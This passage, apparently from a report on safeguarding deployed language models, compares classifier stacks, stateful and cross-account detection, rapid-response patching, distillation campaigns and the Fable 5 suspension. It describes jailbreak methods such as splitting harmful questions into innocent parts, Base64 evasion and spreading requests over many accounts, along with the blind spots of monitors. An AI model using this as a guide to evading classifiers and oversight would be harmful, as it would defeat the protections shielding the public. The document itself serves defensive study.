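| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
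| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They took 30 hours to find its one serious vulnerability, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions.

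The clearest improvement is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. If the separate classifiers added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been as weak as the separate classifiers, 198,000 requests would have exposed between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

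The new design also doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their updated version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier alone.

Vulnerabilities per thousand requests is a sensible measure of how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but it doesn't describe the risk from someone who already has one. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

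### Several guards at once

A business that can't build its own classifiers can combine ready-made guards. Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and together, against five of the stronger attacks from their earlier comparison. They report the relative reduction in the attack success rate, so an 80% reduction would lower a 90% rate to 18%. The attacks kept their budgets of 5 to 80 requests per goal, so a defence had to stop every request to block a goal.

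On the older models Vicuna and GPT-3.5, a perplexity filter alone reduced attack success by 19%, and single methods that modify the request reduced it by 2 to 18%. The guard model WildGuard reduced it by 80% when it read only the request and, surprisingly, by only 71% when it also read the answer. The fixed templates in these attacks may have made the requests look suspicious whatever the model replied. Reading only the request also did more harm to ordinary use, lowering the score for the quality of normal answers by 9.6%, compared with 6.8% when WildGuard read both.

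Luo and Han recommend three combinations and retested them on two newer small models:

| Combination | Reduction on GPT-5.4 mini | Reduction on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless test requests refused | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a change to the request and three output guards | 100% | 96% | about 8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 92% | 96% | 7 to 8% | 0.5 seconds |
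| Two input guards | 90% | 85% | 1.2% | none |

Because any guard in a combination can block an exchange, adding guards catches more attacks but also makes harmless requests more likely to be blocked. The refusal figures come from XSTest's safe questions, which are designed to resemble unsafe ones, so a library would refuse a much smaller share of its ordinary traffic. Neither model refused any of these questions without the added defences.

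Finding the weak point of a commercial service from outside is harder. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) assumed that a service has four checkpoints. Two examine the request, one for its literal wording and one for its intent, and two examine the answer in the same way. They designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate was 22.6%.

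Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also calculated a weighted score of 52.7%, which gives credit for partial leaks. For example, a library assistant might decline to name the murderer in a novel but advise the reader to keep an eye on the gardener. A yes-or-no count could treat that as a refusal, even though the reader has learned a good deal. The weighted score depends on how much credit a partial leak gets, so it is not the share of attacks that worked.

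Techniques aimed at the wording of the request had a weighted score of 13%, and those aimed at the answer scored 72 to 79%. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that checks on answers are the weakest, but that doesn't quite follow, because they could not observe which checks the services ran. A high score might mean that the check on the answer failed, or that there was none. A prompt aimed at that check also has to get past any check on the request and the model's own training.

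### What Anthropic and OpenAI use now

Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers alongside their strongest models. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The system card for the previous version, Fable 5.1, describes safeguards designed to block the same potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5's, with an exception for users who look for vulnerabilities in source code.

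False positives have affected these decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026. It continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm.

OpenAI has used a similar two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues report that its 2025 systems began with a fast classifier that only detected whether an exchange was about biology, and sent the ones that were to a check that used more compute. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and had added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity.

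The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a good example of why a provider might want both. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of the model with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched on and off. With them off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them all along, so the complete system had compensated for a weakness in the model. The test measured refusals, though, and a carefully reworded request might have had a different result.

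### A thousand harmful exchanges in a hundred million

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would flag 950 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones.

The classifier flags 950 harmful exchanges and misses 50. It also flags 0.1% of 99,999,000 harmless exchanges, or about 100,000. The provider therefore has about 101,000 flags, and fewer than 1 in 100 is correct. In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful is

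P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a second check examines only the flagged exchanges. It detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, independently of the first check. This leaves 855 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half are now correct. But the second check also misses 95 harmful exchanges that the first one caught, which raises the total missed from 50 to 145.

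This makes human review much more practical. If each flag takes two minutes to assess, reviewing 101,000 flags would take about 420 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing the 1,855 flags that remain after the second check would take eight.

The calculation depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both tend to flag chemistry homework, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. If it confirmed 10% of those false alarms instead of 1%, about 10,000 false flags would remain, and only 8% of all flags would be correct.

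Two classifiers trained in similar ways probably share mistakes. In Luo and Han's tests, Llama Guard as an output guard cut the attacks' success rate to 33% of its unguarded level, and WildGuard cut it to 29%. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have cut it to about 10%, but the actual figure was 16%. The estimate is rough because these are averages over several attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with a separate classifier's, although all had learned from the same kind of examples. This is a good reason to pair a probe with a separate classifier.

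The 95% detection rate is an average, and it may be close to zero for an attacker who has found a wording that the classifier misses. Exchanges that the classifier doesn't flag never reach the second check.

### Blocking now or reviewing later

The certainty a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. Blocking every flagged exchange in the example would block about one harmless exchange in a thousand, which many services could accept. Banning every flagged account would be unacceptable, since over 99% of the flags are false.

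Let H be the harm from one answer that gets through, and c the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless exchange, measured on the same scale. Blocking a flagged exchange is worthwhile if PH is greater than (1 − P)c, or

H/c > (1 − P)/P.

After only the first check, blocking is worthwhile if a harmful answer is at least about 105 times as bad as a mistaken block. After both checks, the threshold falls to about 1.2 times. An answer that gives real help with a biological weapon would easily exceed the higher threshold, so the provider should block it at the first flag. An answer that reveals the ending of a novel might not, so the library could briefly hold it back while the second check runs. Only about one exchange in a thousand reaches the second check, so most readers would notice no delay.

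Later review can be slower and more careful because users aren't waiting for it. A provider can use a larger model or ask a person who knows the subject. This may be reasonable for borderline exchanges in which one answer does little damage. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into those to allow, monitor or block, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

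The delay matters less for a long project, since a reviewer who closes the account on the second day still prevents most of the answers. But the library reader wanted only the name of the person who did it, and already has it when a reviewer finds the exchange the next morning. At that point, the reviewer can only suspend the account or watch it more closely.

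## Linking requests within and across accounts

Stateful detection compares a request with earlier ones from the same account or other accounts. Researchers developed it to catch attackers who search for a weakness by trial and error, so it works less well against those who already know one.

### Detecting a search

A very slight change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can find such a change by submitting an image, reading the label, adjusting some pixels and repeating this thousands of times.

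Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for this kind of search, which works because the attacker's images are almost identical. A neural network converts each image x into 256 numbers, E(x), so that images that look alike get similar numbers. The detector stores these numbers for each user's recent images. When a new image arrives, it finds the 50 nearest stored images, x₁ to x₅₀, and computes their average distance:

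(1/50) Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.

The detector flags the image if this value falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 0.1% of ordinary images. They assumed that the provider closes the account after each flag, so the number of flags equals the number of accounts an attack uses up.

Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one drew an average of 288 flags in about 14,700 queries and the other 6,377 in about 325,000. Both averaged one flag for every 51 queries. This is the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier images before it can flag the next one and starts afresh after each flag. Chen and colleagues' most effective attempt to disguise the search still drew 97 flags. If the provider kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker would need more than a year to avoid all 97 flags by waiting.

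The detector needs 50 similar images to detect an attack, so it "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", in which the attacker prepares an image on another model without first querying the target. These attacks are the image counterpart of single-query jailbreaks prepared on another model. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the detector with a classifier that they had trained on altered images from other models. The training cut the success rate of one transfer attack from 74% to 14%, but it raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 8% to 15%.

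*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that a detector based on similarity alone also flags harmless sequences, such as one photograph resubmitted with different amounts of noise. The paper's detector adds a second check and flagged none of these sequences in the test.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests that the system has already refused. This restriction should prevent many false alarms, because hundreds of library readers may ask about the same bestseller, but few will send a dozen versions of a question the assistant declined to answer.

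### Adding up flags

Repeat requests give the provider more evidence about a user, and that evidence can accumulate quickly. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is abusive, that all its requests are harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the account is abusive by 0.95/0.001, or 950.

After one flag, the odds are still about 105 to 1 that the account is honest, but after two they are 9 to 1 that it is abusive. Three independent flags multiply the original odds of abuse by 950³, or about 857 million, bringing them to roughly 8,600 to 1. Three flags could therefore justify a ban even if the classifier is much too inaccurate to justify one after a single flag.

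Unflagged requests are evidence of honesty. If an account has sent n requests and drawn s flags, with detection rate d and false-positive rate f, then

odds after = odds before × (d/f)ˢ × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ˢ.

With these numbers, each unflagged request divides the odds by about 20. That is too large a reduction for an abuser who mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones, but a provider can't ignore the unflagged requests. An honest user has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of drawing three false flags over 50 requests, and about a 58% chance over 3,000. A rule that bans accounts at the third flag, no matter how far apart the flags are, would eventually ban many of the service's most active users.

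### When the same miss repeats

The calculation also depends on the flags being independent. Suppose a library reader learns the endings of 25 novels, with one request per novel, using a wording that draws a flag only 2% of the time. If each request had an independent 2% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

But an input classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time. If the reader changes only the title of the novel, the score may barely change, so a wording that got through once will probably get through again. An output classifier has a better chance of catching a repeat, since it scores a different answer each time.

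Let q be the chance that a particular wording draws a flag on any one request. It varies between wordings, and the chance that an attacker draws at least one flag in n requests is

1 − average of (1 − q)ⁿ,

taken over all the wordings that attackers use. An average flag rate of 2% is compatible with very different results:

| How the 2% average comes about | At least one flag in 25 requests | At least one flag in 500 requests |
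|---|---|---|
| Every wording draws a flag 2% of the time | 40% | over 99.9% |
| One wording in ten draws a flag 20% of the time, the others never | 10% | 10% |
| One wording in 50 always draws a flag, the others never | 2% | 2% |

In all three cases, 500 requests draw ten flags on average, but in the last case, 98% of projects of that length would never draw a flag. A provider therefore can't infer from the average that such a project is almost certain to end in a ban.

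Real detectors seem to have blind spots of this kind. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that specialised guard models recognised some known jailbreak patterns, but their detection rates could fall close to zero for Base64, or even for harmful questions asked directly. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a newer monitor, a probe, on recorded attacks that had already beaten other safeguards. Without the probe, at least one attack succeeded for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. With it, 16 behaviours still had a successful attack that the probe did not flag. Most attackers would have had to find another prompt, but anyone with an unflagged prompt could probably have used it repeatedly.

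Random review avoids part of this problem because the selection does not depend on how an exchange is worded. If a stronger model reread a random 1% of all exchanges, it would have a 22% chance of reading at least one from a person who sent 25. It would still have to recognise the harm, and on a service with 100 million exchanges a day it would have to read a million a day.

### Linking by meaning

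Linking requests is most useful when no single exchange shows misuse by itself. A library reader could work out the murderer in a mystery novel by asking separately who was in the house at midnight, who inherited the money and which character owned the gloves.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 50 hard biology questions that well-defended models usually refuse. A small model without safeguards split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, this produced the right answer 51% of the time, compared with 1% for direct questions and at most 19% for any of four kinds of jailbreak. Some of those right answers were probably guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. On several less cautious models, the best jailbreak did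 at least as well as splitting.

Brown and colleagues found that the split questions were much harder than the jailbreak prompts to distinguish from harmless questions. They propose keeping a record of each user's past requests and answers and blocking the user when the record as a whole indicates misuse. This requires the user to keep the same account, and they acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts to evade it.

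Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, describe a detector that does without accounts. It sees only the text of requests, in one stream that mixes all users together, and converts each request into two lists of numbers. One list, s, represents what the request literally asks. The other, z, comes from a model that Sun and colleagues trained to give similar numbers to different parts of the same harmful project, even if the parts have no words in common. TwinGate compares both lists with those of every stored request j:

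m(text) = maxⱼ s · sⱼ

m(goal) = maxⱼ z · zⱼ.

If m(text) is above a threshold, the request nearly repeats an earlier one, so TwinGate gives it the same verdict. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request only if m(goal) is above a separate threshold.

In tests, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful projects that were not in its training data, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A project counted as caught if TwinGate blocked any part of it, even the last. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so an attacker would typically have had one or two answers by then.

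TwinGate did even better against a program that kept trying new ways to split a request. It cut the program's success rate from 99% to 9%, partly by storing failed attempts and using them to recognise later ones. Even attackers who knew exactly how TwinGate worked succeeded no more than 18% of the time.

A single-query jailbreak gives TwinGate much less information. Sun and colleagues designed it for projects split across several requests, and the first request in a project gets through because there is no earlier one to match. If that request is a working jailbreak, the rule about near-repeats, which protects honest people who ask popular questions, could then let through copies from other users.

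Running such a detector on a large service would also be difficult. A graphics processor with 40 GB of memory could hold about 6 million requests. A service that receives 100 million a day would fill it in less than an hour and a half. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by merging similar old requests, and detection still worked well with enough memory for only a quarter of the traffic. But at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the service would block 200,000 harmless requests a day.

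### Thousands of accounts with a few requests each

Reports on distillation provide the best public evidence of how attackers spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for several campaigns that it attributes to Chinese companies, and Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's earlier figures for Alibaba. Dividing the exchanges by the accounts and days gives a rough idea of how busy each account was:

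| Campaign, as Anthropic attributes it | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million in a day | up to 860 |

Anthropic does not say whether these accounts stayed within their rate limits, and an average can hide short bursts. But even 860 requests a day, if spaced uniformly, is about 36 an hour, which is within the library's limit of sixty an hour.

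Anthropic identified the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026 by what the accounts had in common. It found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The prompts also followed a pattern. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but hundreds of accounts were sending tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

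Attempts to make accounts look unrelated can leave a pattern too. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) examines a tool that creates free accounts in bulk and gives each one a randomised browser fingerprint, the technical details a website can use to recognise a browser. Dekker argues that this randomisation can help defenders find the accounts.

The same kinds of link could expose a shared jailbreak. If 300 library readers sent questions with the same odd opening in one week, and every answer named a murderer, the library could detect the pattern even if no classifier had flagged any of the exchanges. With only three readers, the pattern would be hard to tell from coincidence. The distillation campaigns sent hundreds of thousands or millions of requests, so catching them is little evidence of how well a provider would detect a prompt used by a few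 people.

Linking should also help against automated searches for new jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* search drew many flags, and Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues conclude from it that providers also need "batch-level monitoring", which examines many exchanges together. If an attacker then uses the finished prompt from a new account, most of that evidence remains tied to the accounts used for the search.

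### Bans, identity checks and trusted access

Linking accounts helps only if the provider can then act against the people behind them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators review suspicious activity, try to identify who is responsible and ban the accounts involved. This can take time. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* announced action against a campaign whose earliest known activity was in the first week of July, though it is unclear when OpenAI first noticed it.

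Determined users often return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models. The operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

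An account is also an unreliable proxy for a person. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Adding up flags on such an account would combine evidence about unrelated people. Other operators used keys stolen from legitimate companies, so an automatic ban would cut off the victim.

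Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Anthropic may ask for verification when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that fraudsters often exploited.

Trusted-access programmes verify users before giving them sensitive capabilities, so they can work even against someone who needs only one request. Anthropic argues that advanced biology requires such programmes because a classifier can't reliably tell what a researcher intends. Its cases support the point about classifiers, since several of the researchers were doing work that could lead to either medicines or weapons. The cases also suggest that a good affiliation is not enough, because one user planning experiments on dangerous bird flu worked at an institution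 Anthropic considered credible. Trusted access may also shut out honest researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

### Privacy and wrongful bans

A provider can link requests only if it keeps some record of them, and that record creates a privacy risk. Chen and colleagues' detector limits the risk by storing 256 numbers for each image instead of the image, and TwinGate can compare requests in a similar way. These numbers are harder to read than the originals, but they must still carry information about the content for the comparison to work.

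Some customers pay for services that keep no content. A law firm or a hospital could have good reasons to want this, but the covert virology platform also used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic now considers some retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology. A provider could compromise by offering services without retention for ordinary work and requiring records for the most dangerous subjects, but it would need a reliable way to tell them apart.

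Investigations can expose the private data of people who have done nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. When Anthropic investigated, it found confidential company data and login details from people who didn't know their messages were being sent to Anthropic.

False flags, like misses, tend to repeat. Suppose the 0.1% false-positive rate is an average, and a toxicologist's legitimate questions are flagged 5% of the time. In 50 requests, the toxicologist would have a 46% chance of at least three flags, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a typical user. Treating the three flags as independent would multiply the odds of abuse by 857 million, but most of that increase would come from counting the same mistake three times.

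A provider can reduce this risk by checking whether the flags have a common innocent cause before acting on the total. It can also start with an easily reversed measure, such as an identity check or a temporary hold, and let the user explain. Banning one account has little effect on a distiller with thousands of spare accounts, but it could cut off a toxicologist with a single account from a tool they rely on for work.

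## Closing a working prompt after its first use

Even when a jailbreak works on the first request, the provider can limit how often it works afterwards. To do so, the provider has to discover that the wording works, reproduce the result, update a safeguard, search past traffic for earlier uses and act on the accounts behind them.

The damage depends on how long the fix takes and how often people use the prompt. If people get λ harmful answers a day from a prompt, and the fix comes T days after its first use, they get λT harmful answers in total. At ten a day, a week's delay allows 70. But the rate rarely stays constant once somebody shares the prompt. If it starts at ten a day and doubles daily, the total is 30 after two days and 1,270 after seven.

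Part of the delay is better counted in uses than in days. Suppose that reviewers and monitors have a chance c of noticing each use, independently of the others. They need 1/c uses on average to discover the prompt, and if the repair then takes R days, the expected total is

1/c + λR.

If c is 5%, discovery takes 20 uses on average. A prompt used 100 times a day reaches that point in about five hours, and a one-day repair then allows another 100 answers. A prompt used once a week goes unnoticed for 20 weeks, and the repair time hardly matters. Faster repairs therefore help most against popular prompts and better detection helps most against rare ones, though neither can bring the total below one answer.

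### A thousand variants from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a provider could block an attack after seeing only a few successful examples. They assumed the provider could recognise a harmful answer afterwards but not while the model was writing it. Their six kinds of attack included ciphers, iterative rewording and a multi-turn attack. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind the guard model Llama Guard 2.

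Peng and colleagues gave another language model one successful example of each attack and had it write 1,000 variants that kept the style but asked for different harmful things. The library's provider could likewise use one reader's request for a contrasting review to produce similar requests about hundreds of other novels.

The best of five ways to use the variants was to fine-tune the guard on them, together with harmless requests. This cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new requests in the same style and by 93.6% on altered versions of the attacks, such as a test in Morse code after training on a Caesar cipher and a number code. Over both kinds of test, the success rate was 12% when the guard was trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it was also trained on the variants.

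The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but Peng and colleagues drew the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection, so the increase might be larger in a real service. They also fixed the altered attacks in advance, and nobody tried to beat the updated guard.

Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can do substantial harm. It is suited to stopping misuse that requires extended interaction with the model, because the provider can block the jailbreak before the attacker finishes.

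### How guards age

A guard also needs updating because the attacks in circulation change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of that week's traffic as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the detector they didn't retrain missed 4.2%. Retraining on correct human labels did no better. However, when the detector started with only one week of human labels and was retrained every two months, it did no better than one that was never retrained.

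The slow change that made this possible is partly due to the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were made by drawing repeatedly from 76 public prompts, weighted by users' votes on a sharing site, and inserting different harmful questions. A prompt that nobody has posted could look quite different. When Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were missing from the training data, it caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other.

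The second method, active monitoring, can work from one exchange. If an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the jailbreak wording from the question inside it. The monitor inserts ten other harmful questions into the same wording and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the wording as a jailbreak. The library's provider could test a suspicious question in much the same way, by swapping in other novels and checking whether the assistant gives away their endings too.

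Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful attacks of one unfamiliar kind and 79% of the other. It can work from a single query, provided that the first check recognises the answer as harmful. But it misses wordings tailored to one question, and a prompt that works only on the provider's own model might fail on the small model. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts rather than for automatic retraining.

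*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) presents a detector that signals when incoming attacks as a whole have changed enough that a guard may need recalibrating. It averages over a window of requests, so it can't determine whether any one prompt is a successful jailbreak.

### Repair times in production

The best public timings come from the security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated system that has updated the company's small guard model since April 2026. People spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing examples. The system then writes about 4,000 training examples in five hours, checks them in three and retrains the guard in six. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs another round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the work was done by hand.

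For a prompt that yields 100 harmful answers a day, the automated repair would allow 67 to 100 more answers, and the manual one 167 to 375.

These times don't include the time needed to discover a technique. Sangfor's staff supply at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique before the system starts. For new subjects of harm, an automatic alert requires a cluster of at least 30 similar conversations. A prompt that only a few people use may never produce that many, though staff can learn of a technique from researchers or forums instead.

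In two months the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the training examples are also weak in such languages. An update can also make a guard block fewer harmless requests. The original guard caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

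### Searching past traffic

Once a provider knows what a working prompt looks like, it can search stored traffic for earlier uses. The search can't take back an answer, but it can show how many people got one, which accounts they used, and whether the person who reported the prompt was the first to find it.

The search of stored exchanges needs a more precise test than a live guard does. A service with 100 million exchanges a day stores 3 billion in 30 days. A guard with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 3 million harmless exchanges, making a few hundred real uses hard to find. If a search for the prompt's distinctive wording matched only one harmless exchange in 10 million, it would return about 300 false matches, which a reviewer could read in a day or two. This search would miss reworded versions of the prompt, so the provider may need a second search based on the model's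 answers.

A provider can search only the data it has kept. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can research and mitigate jailbreaks, although the policy "carries real costs" with customers. Under 30-day retention, a provider that discovers a prompt 45 days after its first use has already lost the first 15 days of evidence. In the rare case where discovery takes 20 weeks, it would have lost most of the evidence.

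### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a government intervening in this cycle. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, along with its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

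Anthropic received the order barring foreign nationals from both models at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. It suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

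Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Moussouris, an outside expert, also thought the finding minor. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Fortune (2026) explains the worry that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

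No public account gives the number of requests this took. Moussouris describes a refused request, an accepted one and the manual steps that followed. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* mentions "a series of prompts". Someone who already knew the accepted wording could presumably have skipped the refused request, but the researchers needed more than one exchange to find that wording, and perhaps several more to produce the scripts. The episode is therefore not a confirmed single-query jailbreak.

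Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks proactively and notify the government of malicious activity.

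Suspending a model stops all misuse while the developer works on a repair, but it also stops all legitimate use. That could be worth it for a jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon, but it is hard to justify for one that reproduces what other public models already do. Few models would stay available if every working jailbreak were grounds for suspension. The security company 0DIN says that 11 jailbreaks from its existing catalogue also worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release.

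### Should one query raise the rating?

After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four scores:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
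| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

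The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the answer is especially dangerous, if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes the risk materially worse.

A jailbreak already scores high on ease of weaponisation if it works on a single prompt or on the first or second try. But this criterion measures the attacker's effort, not how much warning the provider gets. A program can retry a prompt 500 times with almost no human effort, yet the provider then has 500 requests to notice instead of one.

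There is a good case for raising a rating further because of that lost warning, but only if one answer is valuable to an attacker. If the harm requires months of questions, the provider will have other chances to intervene. If the answer is freely available elsewhere, the number of queries shouldn't matter. A one-query jailbreak of the library's assistant would still be a trivial problem.

A rival scale from CNAS would rate the same jailbreak differently. It scores universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how widely available it is, and "depth", meaning whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. None of these criteria includes the number of failed attempts. A prompt that works on the first try but only for a single exchange would score high on Anthropic's ease of weaponisation and presumably low on CNAS's depth. A provider deciding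 how fast to respond would want to know both scores.

### Who gets to know

Providers often depend on outsiders to find a working prompt, especially one that leaves few traces. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that the reporting system discourages outsiders from doing this. Both have first-hand experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

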